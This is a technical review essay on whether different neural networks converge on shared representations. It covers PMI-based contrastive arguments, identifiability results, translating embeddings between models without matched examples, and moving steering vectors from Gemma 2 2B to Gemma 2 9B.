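The mathematical part of the argument concerns contrastive learning, in which a network learns to distinguish pairs of items that belong together from random pairs. Huh and colleagues imagine a world made up of a sequence of events. Each event has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either. Two items form a positive pair if their events happen close together in time, and a negative pair if they are sampled independently. The network gives each item an embedding, and the inner product of two embeddings is the network's estimate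 of the log-odds that the pair is positive.

Suppose there are ten equally common events, which form five couples such as snow and skier, or beach and surfer. In a random draw of two events, each ordered combination has a probability of 1%. Events close together in time follow a different pattern:

| Pair | Close in time | Random draw | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and snow | 4% | 1% | 4 | 2 |
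| Snow and skier | 2% | 1% | 2 | 1 |
| Snow and any one of the other eight | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5 | −1 |

The last column is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

It is positive for events that occur together more often than chance would produce, and zero for unrelated ones.

If the network sees equally many positive and negative pairs, four out of five snow-and-snow pairs are positive. The correct log-odds are log₂(4/1) = 2, which is exactly the PMI. A different mix of positive and negative pairs shifts every entry by the same constant. A network f that minimises its training error therefore satisfies

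f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

and its kernel is the PMI table plus a constant.

If one network is trained only on the pictures and another only on the captions, both learn from the same table, because the pictures of snow and a skier appear near each other exactly as often as their captions do. Both networks therefore end with the same kernel, up to the constant, which cancels out of the distances. The squared distance between snow and skier is 2 + 2 − 2×1 = 2 in both networks, and between snow and beach it is 2 + 2 − 2×(−1) = 6. Since all distances match, a rotation and a shift map one set of embeddings onto the other.

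Suitable embeddings don't always exist. If snow appeared near snow only as often as chance, but snow and skiers appeared together twice as often as chance, their vectors would need an inner product larger than the squared length of either, which is impossible. Huh and colleagues prove that embeddings exist under a strict smoothness condition, which requires that no two different events occur together more often than chance. The original snow-and-skier world violates this condition, but suitable embeddings exist there anyway.

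"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested part of the argument on colours. It sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from the small photographs in CIFAR-10, computed the PMI of each pair of colours, and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that those with high PMI were close together. For language, it put each of 20 colour words into three short sentences and arranged the words by the distances between a language model's embeddings. It did this with two language models, one trained by contrast and the other by filling in missing words. After rotation and rescaling, all the layouts roughly matched a colour space designed to follow human perception.

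The experiment was small, with twenty colours compared in three dimensions. The colour representation for pictures also came from counting pixels rather than from a trained network, so the result supports the claim that pictures and text contain similar statistics more than the claim that networks converge on them.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) raises four objections to the PMI explanation. Co-occurrence may differ between data sets and between pictures and text. Embeddings have at most a few thousand entries, too few to reproduce an arbitrary PMI table for billions of items. Models such as CLIP learn a scaling factor during training, which changes the optimum. It is also unclear why language models, which aren't trained contrastively, should reproduce PMI at all.

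Two models may learn different representations even if both are trained contrastively. Shi and colleagues prove that, in an idealised finite world, two common contrastive objectives produce the same order of distances but different distances. A squared distance D under one objective becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) under the other, where t is a training setting. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. Each item has the same nearest neighbours under both objectives, but rotating and rescaling one set of embeddings cannot make it match the other.

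### What next-word prediction determines

For language models there is a more direct result, from identifiability theory, which studies how far a model's behaviour determines its internals. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that compute the probability of each possible next token y after a text x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

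where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Here f(x) is the activation at the end of the network, and g(y) is a vector that the model stores for token y. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form.

Suppose two such models give identical probabilities after every text. Take two tokens, say "cat" and "dog". The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is (g(cat) − g(dog)) · f(x), because the denominator cancels, and both models must agree on this number. If activations have M entries, M pairs of tokens give M such equations. With the differences between token vectors as the rows of a matrix L, and a prime marking the second model, they read

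L f(x) = L′ f′(x), so f(x) = L⁻¹L′ f′(x)

The same matrix turns one model's activations into the other's for every text. The proof requires L and L′ to be invertible, which researchers call the diversity condition. Meeting this condition requires more tokens than dimensions, and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is far larger than its width.

The matrix can be any invertible matrix A, not just a rotation. Multiplying all activations by A, and all token vectors by the inverse of its transpose, leaves every prediction unchanged. Steering vectors must be multiplied by A, like the activations, while directions used to read information from the activations must be multiplied by the inverse transpose. These two matrices are equal for a rotation, which is why a rotation suffices for output sensitivities, the directions in which a change to the activation most affects the output.

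A contrastive learner like Huh and colleagues' has less freedom because it takes the inner product of two outputs of the same network. Any matrix that changed the outputs' lengths or the angles between them would change the learner's predictions, so only rotations leave the predictions unchanged. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) gives a stronger result for a more restricted case. It assumes that uniformly distributed hidden factors generate the data and that the learner uses the matching measure of distance, which must not be the ordinary Euclidean one. Under these assumptions, the network recovers the factors themselves, up to their order, sign and scale.

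The result for language models has conditions that real pairs of models rarely meet. The two models need the same list of tokens and the same width, although *All or None* (2024) relaxes the requirements on width and diversity. The theorem also covers only the end of the network, while researchers often add steering vectors in the middle layers.

Most importantly, real models make similar but not identical predictions. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, while their activations remain far from any linear relationship. Differences in the probabilities the models give to very unlikely tokens barely affect the divergence. After "The capital of France is", two models might both give "Paris" a probability of 0.9999 but rank "Rome" and "banana" in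 opposite orders, and the equations above also depend on the ratio between those two small probabilities.

The problem also occurs in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found pairs that performed about equally well but had quite dissimilar representations. They also prove that two models must have similar representations if their outputs are close under a different measure, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) pursues the same idea with logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. The guarantee therefore requires two language models to agree about unlikely words, not just to predict text well.

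### A theorem for pictures and text

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a version of the hypothesis for joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. A JEPA learns to give two views of the same thing similar embeddings. It could do this trivially by giving everything the same embedding, so training also forces the embeddings to spread out. The proof is complete for the whitened version, in which the entries of the embeddings must average zero, vary equally and be uncorrelated.

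The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, in which different states always have different pictures and different captions. One network trains on pictures and another on captions, and both receive the same pairings of states, such as snow with skier. Their training is therefore the same optimisation problem with different names for the items. If that problem has only one solution up to rotation, their representations must match up to rotation.

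A whitened JEPA with k numbers per embedding records the k strongest patterns in the pairings. Uniqueness also requires pattern k to be clearly stronger than pattern k + 1. In the ten-event world, four patterns of equal strength (0.5) distinguish the five couples from each other, and five weaker ones (0.2) distinguish the partners within each couple. Two networks with four numbers per embedding agree because both learn which couple an event belongs to. With three, each network must drop some of this information, and they may drop different parts. Balestriero and LeCun show that if the pairings differ, the error after the best rotation is at most proportional to that difference divided by the gap in strength between patterns k and k + 1.

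The choice of pairs therefore matters a great deal. Two captions of one photograph share only the scene, but two masked fragments of a single caption also share its wording. Next-word prediction resembles the masked fragments, since a passage and its continuation have the same author and style. This comparison is partly heuristic, so Balestriero and LeCun tested it by training the same small text network in several ways on captions from the Flickr30k collection. They compared each version with a separately trained image network on 1,000 test pairs:

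| Training of the text network | Neighbour score, k = 10 |
|---|---|
| JEPA, different captions of one image | 0.062 |
| JEPA, masked fragments of one caption | 0.047 |
| Next-word prediction | 0.042 |
| Next-word prediction on two captions of one image in a row | 0.043 |
| Chance | 0.010 |

Showing the next-word model both captions barely helped, so the gain came from the training objective and not just from the extra information.

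Balestriero and LeCun then trained a text network with 109 million parameters on texts from 940 million web images. On the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs that Huh and colleagues used, its neighbour score with DINOv2 was 0.184. Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.154 and Llama-3-70B 0.151, although both have more than 600 times as many parameters. The same small network, trained on the same texts to predict the next word, reached 0.111.

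The comparison with the large models is less controlled than the one with the small next-word model. An image captioner that uses CLIP as its vision component wrote two of the three texts for each web image, so the training data contained some knowledge of how pictures relate to text. In a smaller experiment without a captioner, the score was 0.060 instead of 0.107. Another training run with a different setting reached only 0.121, which lowers the average of the four runs to 0.168. DINOv2 also learned from crops of single photographs, so the experiment doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem.

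Still, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that alignment increases with general ability. A small network that only embeds text matched a vision model better than language models that can do far more did.

Balestriero and LeCun also compared an unconstrained matrix with a rotation (strictly, the equivalent for spaces of different widths) for connecting DINOv2 to a caption writer trained only on text. They fitted both maps on 30,000 Flickr pairs. On Flickr, the unconstrained matrix scored slightly higher on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions (0.531 against 0.504). On COCO, another collection of photographs, the rotation scored clearly higher (0.802 against 0.635), apparently because the unconstrained matrix had fitted peculiarities of the Flickr pairs.

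### Shared attributes, bias and noise

Bangachev and colleagues offer an account that depends less on the training objective. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and propose that what models share is which attributes each object has. An embedding is then

f(x) = A(z ⊙ m) + noise

The list z has a one for each attribute x has and a zero for every other. The list m sets how strongly the model expresses each attribute, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the columns of A are the model's feature directions. A snowman might be white, cold and round in every model, but an image model might express "round" more strongly than a language model does. Only z is the same for all models. Differences in m and A are the models' biases, and the noise depends on how well a model has learned about x.

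On this account, two embeddings are close mainly when the objects share many attributes. That would explain why models can agree on neighbours but not on exact distances.

To test this idea, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of embeddings from 24 models, including language models, text-embedding models, vision models and models trained on both images and text. Two models' sparse features usually had more neighbours in common than their original embeddings did, especially between images and text. Subtracting each model's average embedding and rescaling also raised the agreement for every pair of models. The two gains may partly overlap, because the team discarded features that were active on more than a tenth of the inputs, which, like subtracting the average, removes some of what a model's embeddings have in common.

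Their evidence on noise comes from single English words. They ordered the words from common to rare and compared language models with text-embedding models on 500 words at a time. The neighbour score was lower for rarer words, falling roughly linearly with one over the square root of word frequency. The error of an average scales the same way, becoming ten times as large with a hundredth of the examples. The trend held among words that form a single token in every model, and among nouns, verbs or adjectives alone.

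The frequencies describe English in general, not each model's training data, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters. But if noise is the explanation, a steering vector for a rare concept should transfer less well than one for a common concept.

Shared attributes alone don't guarantee a usable map. A matrix between two 5,376-dimensional spaces can send 5,376 independent directions anywhere, but those choices determine where it sends every other direction. If models have millions of feature directions, two models could share every attribute and still have no single matrix that matches all the directions. In their work on moving steering vectors from small language models to larger ones, Bello and colleagues start from a similar idea, that all models share a universal feature space.

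### Different information in pictures and text

The main objection to a common representation is that pictures and text carry different information. The PMI argument holds only if each event matches exactly one picture and one caption, but the caption "a dog on a beach" fits thousands of photographs.

Huh and colleagues accept this and weaken their claim. They suggest that two models should agree up to a limit, which depends on how much information their inputs share and on each model's capacity. They argue that the limit may not matter much in practice, since CLIP learns only what pictures and captions have in common and still does well on purely visual tasks. Their finding that longer captions raise the scores is consistent with such a limit. But unless someone measures the limit separately, researchers can attribute any low score to it.

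Balestriero and LeCun prove that every dimension a whitened network uses for details of its own medium, such as wording, adds to the error that remains after the best rotation. They estimated how much of an embedding depends on the scene using Flickr30k, which has five captions for each photograph. In the 32 strongest dimensions, the share that depended on the scene was 80% for the JEPA trained on different captions and 61% for next-word prediction. These shares imply errors of at least 12.6 and 25.1, on a scale where unrelated embeddings would have an error of 64. The measured errors were 33.5 and 40.3, so wording accounts for a good part of the mismatch but not all.

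Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, attribute partial agreement between models to the structure of their training data. They built pairs of artificial languages whose grammars share the upper levels, which stand for content, but have different symbols and rules at the lower levels, and trained a separate transformer on each language. A sentence and its translation had similar neighbours in the middle layers of the two models, and less similar ones near the input and output. The match was closer when the languages shared more levels. A model needs the surface details to predict the next word, so agreement should remain partial even between perfect models.

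The objection is weaker for two language models, because both learn from text, though not from the same text. Even so, there is no general guarantee that their representations will agree. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, 2025) allow for observations that lose information or vary at random, and relate the similarity of two kernels to the error of a stitched model. But they assume the similarity and don't prove that training will produce it.

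### What follows for a denoiser

The results on next-word prediction are about as relevant to an image generator's text encoder as to other language models. None of the theorems covers the denoiser, whose training objective is neither contrastive nor next-word prediction, so the following is inference.

A denoiser is trained to minimise squared error, so its best prediction for a given noisy latent, value of t and prompt is the average direction from noise to picture over all the cases consistent with those inputs. This average is the same for any two denoisers trained on the same pictures and captions with the same compressor, so their outputs should become more alike as they improve.

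Image generators with identical outputs need not have matching activations. The proof for language models works because the vocabulary is larger than the width of the network, so the predictions determine every entry of the final activation. A denoiser's output is much narrower. Qwen-Image-2.0 outputs 64 numbers per cell of the latent, while activations in large networks have thousands, so identical outputs would determine only a small part of the final activations.

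The closest proven result is Shi and colleagues' for linear autoencoders, which, like denoisers, minimise squared error. Without weight decay, the best solutions can differ by any invertible matrix. If denoisers behave similarly, a general matrix should map activations between them better than a rotation does. This is weak guidance, because several of Shi and colleagues' predictions failed on trained networks that didn't meet the conditions of their theorems.

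Doshi and colleagues' account is more encouraging. They cite earlier work showing that, for data with the kind of layered structure they study, the best denoiser uses belief propagation, a method that passes evidence up and down those layers. The best next-word predictor uses it too. A denoiser would then also have to work out the abstract content of a picture, especially when heavy noise hides the details. The denoiser's middle layers at high noise would be the most promising place to look for structure shared with another generator, but Doshi and colleagues trained only next-word predictors, so they did not test this.

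## Translating text embeddings between models without matched examples

Researchers normally need anchor inputs to fit a map between two models, and similarity scores also require running the same inputs through both. But if two models arrange texts in the same shape, that shape alone might be enough to find the map. Given model A's embeddings of some texts and model B's embeddings of different texts, a program would rotate one set of points until it fitted the other.

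The four-word example from the start shows how this can fail. "Kitten", "cat", "puppy" and "dog" form a square in both models. After centring, eight rotations and reflections place one square exactly on the other, but only one of them matches every word with itself. Adding a fifth word, "wolf", at (4, 1) in model A and (−1, 4) in model B leaves only that fit, because its distances to the other four words all differ. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) also argue in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* that the less symmetry a shape has, the more useful it is for finding the map.

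### Roots in word translation

The idea comes from work on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues noticed that these vectors form similar shapes in different languages, and used a dictionary of 5,000 word pairs to fit a matrix that maps one language's vectors to another's. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Conneau, Lample and colleagues learned the map without a dictionary. They trained a network, the discriminator, to tell mapped English vectors from real Spanish ones, while adjusting the map to make the two harder to tell apart. They then paired words whose vectors were each other's nearest neighbours, used these pairs as a provisional dictionary, and refitted the map as a rotation.

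The top-ranked word was a correct translation for 81.7% of test words from English to Spanish, compared with 81.4% using a real dictionary. From English to Chinese, it was correct for 32.5%, compared with 42.7% using a real dictionary.

A simpler method that matched only the averages and covariances of the two clouds failed. In the whitened embeddings that Balestriero and LeCun study, every rotation leaves these statistics unchanged, so finding the right rotation requires finer details of the clouds' shape.

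The search can also fail when a good map exists, so a failure is only weak evidence that two models' embeddings have different shapes. Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, used five algorithms to make English word embeddings from samples of Wikipedia. Conneau's system matched over 99% of test words when both sets came from the same algorithm, and none when the algorithms differed. Yet a rotation fitted on 5,000 known pairs matched 96.7 to 99.9% in those same cases. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, also found much worse results when the two sets came from different kinds of text.

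### How vec2vec works

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to whole texts in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They imagine someone who has a database of embeddings but neither the texts nor the model that produced them. This person can run a second embedding model, and wants to translate the database into that model's space. Their method, vec2vec, has three stages. An input adapter A₁ converts an embedding x from model 1 into a shared space, a backbone T processes it there, and an output adapter B₂ converts the result into an embedding for model 2:

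F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

The reverse translation, F₂(y) = B₁(T(A₂(y))), uses the same backbone T. All the parts are small neural networks, so the translation can bend and stretch the space as well as rotate it.

Training combines four losses. The adversarial loss works as in Conneau's system, where discriminators learn to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones and the translator learns to produce embeddings that they misclassify. Other discriminators learn to identify which model an embedding in the shared space came from, and the translator is trained against them in the same way. This makes the distributions of embeddings overlap, but it doesn't ensure that the embedding of a recipe is translated into an embedding that also represents a recipe.

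The reconstruction loss penalises any difference between an embedding x and B₁(T(A₁(x))), the result of passing x through the backbone and back to its own model's space. This stops the adapters from discarding information. Cycle consistency requires that F₂(F₁(x)), the embedding after translation to the other model's space and back, also be close to x. A translator could still meet both requirements while getting meanings wrong, for example by mapping recipes to court rulings and court rulings back to recipes.

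The remaining loss makes that kind of swap costly by preserving pairwise similarities. For a batch of embeddings it penalises

Σ (xᵢ · xⱼ − F₁(xᵢ) · F₁(xⱼ))²

so the swap would go unpunished only if recipes were related to all other texts in the same way as rulings are. (The formula printed in the paper compares the x's with translations of the other model's embeddings, which come from different texts. This is probably a slip.)

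When Jha and colleagues removed the similarity loss, the cycle loss or the discriminators in the shared space, matching accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91% to zero. But each of these tests seems to rest on a single training run, and many runs of the complete method also fail.

### How well it translates

The main experiment used five embedding models with 768 numbers per embedding. GTE, E5 and Stella are built on the language model BERT, GTR on T5, and Granite on RoBERTa. For each pair, Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on two separate sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They then translated one model's embeddings of new passages and checked how often the closest of 8,192 real embeddings from the other model belonged to the same passage.

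| Translation | Right match first, vec2vec | Right match first, no translation |
|---|---|---|
| Among GTE, E5 and Stella (6 directions) | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Between models with different bases (14 directions) | 82–100% | 0% |
| From the five models to CLIP | 0–35% | not possible |
| From CLIP to the five models | 0–72% | not possible |

The first row is no evidence for the method, since the three BERT models are compatible without any translation. The second row is impressive.

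The cosine between a translated embedding and the true one ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 for the five main models, although the paper's introduction mentions 0.96. A high cosine does not show that a translation can be matched to the right text. As a baseline, Jha and colleagues used optimal transport, which finds the best overall matching between two sets of points, and they made its task easier by giving it embeddings of the same texts from both models. From Granite to GTE, it reached a cosine of 0.85, almost the same as vec2vec's 0.87, but it almost never ranked the right match first. This is probably because all of a model's embeddings share a large common component, so even a wrong embedding is fairly close to the true one.

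Vec2vec also worked between GTE and a much larger embedding model from the Qwen3 family, with accuracies of 92% and 88% among 1,024 candidates. It did worse on unfamiliar text. Between models with different bases, accuracy was 53 to 100% on tweets but only 1 to 60% on medical records. From GTE to E5, using vec2vec to translate the medical records' embeddings lowered accuracy from 98% to 54%.

CLIP is relevant here because some image generators use its text encoder. Accuracy was 35% for translation from Granite to CLIP and zero from GTE to CLIP. CLIP learned from captions, so it may handle questions and encyclopedia passages poorly. Jha and colleagues also used the Granite translator to search 5,000 photographs by caption. The right photograph was among the top 16 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% when CLIP embedded the captions directly and 0.3% by chance.

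Training was also unreliable. Between related models, 14 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within ten passes through the data, but between unrelated models only 3 of 15 did. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs, but someone without matched texts can't measure accuracy, so they may not know which run to keep. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment for *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* and averaged over runs. They measured error as the share of wrong candidates that lie closer than the right one, which is 0 for a perfect map and 0.5 for a random one. Vec2vec's average error was 0.41.

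Translation is also a privacy risk where it works. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues recovered information about up to 80% of a sample of private emails using only the translated embeddings.

### A linear map instead

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces the network with a single matrix. It first subtracts each model's average embedding and scales every embedding to length one. It then sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, on the assumption that broad themes such as sport or law will appear in any large sample of texts.

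The program next works out which cluster in model A corresponds to which in model B. Suppose each model has only three clusters. In model A, the similarities are 0.6 between sport and medicine, 0.3 between sport and law, and 0.1 between medicine and law. Model B has unlabelled clusters p, q and r, with similarities of 0.1 between p and q, 0.6 between p and r, and 0.3 between q and r. The program multiplies each similarity in model A by the corresponding one in model B and chooses the matching with the largest sum of products. This matches sport with r, medicine with p and law with q, for a sum of 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Twenty clusters allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ matchings, so the program starts with a guess and improves it through local changes instead of trying them all.

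Because one such matching may be wrong, Dar repeats the clustering and matching 30 times. Each text then gets a list of its similarities to all the cluster centres, and these lists are comparable between the two models. Moschella and colleagues used similar lists, but measured similarity to known anchor inputs instead of matched clusters. For each text in A, the program finds the 50 texts in B with the most similar lists and treats the average of their embeddings as that text's partner. A Procrustes fit on these provisional pairs gives a first rotation.

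The program then improves the rotation in up to 100 rounds. In each round, it maps a sample of texts from A, averages their nearest neighbours in B, and fits the rotation again. Finally, it makes a correction using 500 clusters.

Dar tested this on the same 20 directions between the five main models, using 60,000 texts, including 8,192 for testing. The right match ranked first in 96 to 100% of cases, and the results varied little across three runs. A run took less than ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec needs one to seven days on a GPU. The GTR and GTE pair sometimes got stuck at around 90% and needed 30 clusters. Dar did not test CLIP.

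### What a rotation shows

The vec2vec results don't show how similar the original spaces are in shape, because a flexible network might succeed by distorting one space to fit the other. A rotation can't do this because it preserves the distances between points. Dar's final matrix is an average of several rotations, so it isn't exactly a rotation, but Schnaus and colleagues used a strict rotation and made almost no errors on ten pairs of text embedding models. For these models, the overall arrangement of texts is similar enough to identify the map without matched examples, which is stronger evidence of shared shape than a high neighbour score.

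The shapes are still not identical. With the average embedding removed, Dar's mapped embeddings had cosines of 0.49 to 0.71 with the true ones, or angles of about 45 to 61 degrees. That is close enough to find the right text, because unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, but it might not be enough for steering. If a steering vector were 55 degrees off, its unintended part would be larger than its intended part, although a vector averaged over many prompts may have a smaller error than a single text's embedding.

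Text embedding models are also a favourable case for translation. E5 and GTE were trained contrastively, which in theory determines their embeddings up to a rotation, while next-word prediction determines a model's representations only up to an invertible matrix. Rotations work here, but they may not work for activations in the middle layers of a chat model. Both studies translate a single finished embedding per text, while the denoiser in Qwen-Image receives one vector per token. Neither study tests whether adding a translated vector to a running model changes its behaviour.

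Narayanaswamy and colleagues came closer to testing whether one model can use another's translated representations. They trained pairs of identical image classifiers, found a rotation between them without anchors, and used it to stitch the two together. On CIFAR-10, the stitched network classified 72.8% of images correctly, compared with 73.5% using a rotation fitted on 1,024 anchors. For CLIP embeddings and word vectors, their method often still needed some anchors.

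### From text to pictures

Schnaus and colleagues tried to match text embeddings with image embeddings in the same way. Their method, GeoWarP, improves Dar's cluster matching and then alternates between pairing texts with images one to one and refitting the rotation. Over 21 pairs of vision and language models, its average error on captioned photographs was 0.154, compared with 0.223 for mini-vec2vec and roughly chance for vec2vec. With about 40,500 candidates, an error of 0.154 means that about 6,200 wrong captions were, on average, closer than the right one, so the map finds the general kind of scene rather than the exact caption. GeoWarP worked better for model pairs with higher CKA, but computing CKA requires matched examples, so someone without them can't use it to predict how well the method will work.

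In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) reduced the error to 0.0099. They ran seven vision models on one set of images and three language models on a separate set of texts, combined the embeddings within each group, and looked for a single rotation to align the two combined spaces. They counted an error above 0.05 as a failure. Over 105 attempts, the combined method never failed, while vec2vec failed every time, mini-vec2vec 102 times and GeoWarP 68 times.

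The combined method did no better than chance on X-rays and other medical scans with their captions, or on molecules with their descriptions. Usable maps existed, since rotations fitted on matched pairs had errors of only 0.15 for the scans and 0.056 for the molecules. But wrong maps scored higher than these rotations on the measure of fit that the search uses, so a longer search would not have helped.

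Schnaus and colleagues also used their map to generate pictures. They trained a small image generator on photographs without captions, giving it DINOv2's embedding of each photograph in place of a prompt. To generate from text, they embedded a caption with a separate language model and rotated the result into DINOv2's space, so the language model and the rotation served as the text encoder. With no matched pairs, the pictures showed the right broad subject and setting but often lacked details. Adding up to 100 pairs made individual objects clearer. The denoiser receives the same kind of input as in training, so the experiment doesn't test whether vectors can be mapped into the denoiser's own activations.

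## Moving steering vectors from a small language model to a larger one

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) computed steering vectors in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and used a map fitted with anchors to convert them for the larger Gemma 2 9B. They added the converted vectors to the larger model as it ran and compared their effects with those of vectors computed in that model directly. None of the studies on translating embeddings without anchors added a translated vector to a running language model.

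### The hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns two models that share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and that learned from the same data. It holds that each model has some layer for which a single affine map works on every input x of the kind the models were trained on:

h_T(x) ≈ A h_S(x) + p

Here h_S(x) and h_T(x) are the activations of the source and target models, A is a matrix and p is a constant vector. In other passages Bello and colleagues ask only for similar data, but add that the models should share an architecture family. They leave open whether transfer works between unrelated families. A shared tokenizer also makes the map easy to fit, because both models split a text at the same places and every token gives a matching pair of activations.

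Bello and colleagues deliberately leave "≈" undefined. Without a limit on the error, no result from fitting the mapping could refute the hypothesis, so the case for it depends mostly on whether the mapped vectors steer the larger model.

### One feature space and two projections

The argument for an affine map starts from a universal feature space. Suppose all models trained on the same data share a long list of features, each of them a vector with D entries, where D is larger than the width of either model. An input x activates a few features with strengths c(x). If the feature vectors are the rows of a matrix W, the input's position in the universal space is

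u(x) = Wᵀc(x)

Each model sees this space through its own projection, a matrix that reduces D numbers to the model's width. With S as the source model's projection and T as the target's,

h_S(x) = S u(x) + b_S

h_T(x) = T u(x) + b_T

To get from the source to the target, we subtract b_S, undo S, apply T and add b_T. This gives

A = T S⁺ and p = b_T − A b_S

where S⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square.

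The weak step is undoing S. S reduces D numbers to fewer, so many positions in the universal space can produce the same source activation, and S⁺ returns only one of them. The map is exact only if the target's activations don't depend on anything the source has discarded, which is a strong assumption when the source is the smaller model.

A large model with three numbers per activation can give three features, such as dogs, French and capital letters, an entry each. A small model with two numbers per activation might place them 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The formula then maps the small model's dog direction, (1, 0), to (0.67, −0.33, −0.33). This vector pushes the large model towards dogs, but also away from French and capital letters. It is 35 degrees off the large model's own dog direction, (1, 0, 0), which might still be close enough for steering.

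A nonlinear map could do better. If only one feature is active at a time, we can take the inner product of the small model's activation with each of the three directions and replace negative results with zero. For example, a dog activation of strength 2 is (2, 0) in the small model, and its inner products are 2, −1 and −1. Replacing the negatives with zero gives (2, 0, 0), which is exactly the large model's activation.

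The derivation also assumes that an input activates the same features equally strongly in both models. Bangachev and colleagues propose that models represent the same attributes of an object but with different strengths. If so, there may be no single matrix that fits.

### Fitting the map

Bello and colleagues ran both models on ten million tokens from The Pile, a public collection of texts, and adjusted A and p to minimise the average distance between A h_S(x) + p and h_T(x). For the chat versions of the models, a third of the data came from real conversations with chatbots. A training run took about 200 minutes on one chip. Each activation has 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in the 9B model, so A has about 8.3 million entries.

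They write that they chose layers at a similar relative depth because early and late layers have different functions. But their list of training settings gives layer 20 for both models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a collection of sparse autoencoders for these models, lists 26 layers in the 2B model and 42 in the 9B model, so layer 20 is about 77% of the way through the small model but only about 48% of the way through the large one. The matching layer in the large model would have been about layer 32.

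Computing an ordinary steering vector directly in the large model takes a few hundred prompts, while the map needed ten million tokens. The map therefore saves work only if it moves many vectors, or if the source vector came from a tool that takes a lot of compute to build for a large model, such as a sparse autoencoder.

Some algebra shows what a fitted map does to a steering vector v. For an ordinary least-squares fit,

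A v = average over anchors of s(x) (h_T(x) − mean of h_T)

s(x) = (h_S(x) − mean of h_S) · C⁻¹v

where C is the covariance matrix of the source activations. The number s(x) is a score, computed from the small model, for how strongly each anchor shows the concept. The mapped vector is an average of the large model's own activations, weighted by those scores. The recipe for a native vector is similar, except that a person decides which prompts show the behaviour.

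The anchors must therefore include text in which the concept varies. For concepts such as dogs or French, ten million tokens of general text will include such text. A mapped vector can also work even if the two models' kernels differ considerably, as long as the small model's scores pick out the concept and the large model has a direction for it, so successful steering is weaker evidence for a universal feature space than it first appears.

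### Steering Gemma 2 9B

The simplest tests used the 2B model's sparse-autoencoder features for dogs, French and capital letters, which the team found in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features. In one published example, the prompt was a fragment about something that thrives on confusion. Without steering, the 9B model wrote about people's fear of change. With the mapped dog vector, it wrote about a dog-catcher, fleas and a puppy's obedience trial. An arbitrary vector is unlikely to make a model write about dogs, so even a few such examples are evidence of transfer.

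Bello and colleagues also trained a second map, which takes the autoencoder's list of feature strengths instead of the 2B model's activations. To steer towards dogs, they switched on only the dog feature and mapped the result. This worked better than mapping activations, and the map had a lower error on held-out text (5.44 against 5.94). They had predicted this, since computing feature strengths from activations can lose information. But the small model does little more than label the text here, because the map's column for the dog feature is the direction in which the 9B model's activations move when that feature is active in the 2B model.

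The larger test used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about opinions and character, such as whether the model would describe itself as better off working in secret. For each set, Bello and colleagues added either the native vector or the mapped one to the 9B model, at a range of strengths. They measured the model's propensity, which is the logit, or raw score, of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They then compared the two sets of propensities, question by question. These are five of the 13 results:

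| Question set | Mean correlation | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Believes humans are not watching it | 0.98 | 0.009 |
| Narcissism | 0.97 | 0.013 |
| Subscribes to deontology | 0.92 | 0.034 |
| Self-awareness as a text model | 0.81 | 0.030 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.73 | 0.096 |

These correlations measure whether scores under the mapped and native vectors rise and fall together across questions, so they can be high even if the mapped vector has no effect. At a strength of zero, both runs use the unsteered model, so the correlation is exactly 1. Suppose the unsteered propensities on three questions are −2, 0 and 3, and the native vector raises them to −1, 1 and 4. A mapped vector that does nothing leaves them at −2, 0 and 3, and their correlation with the natively steered scores is still 1.

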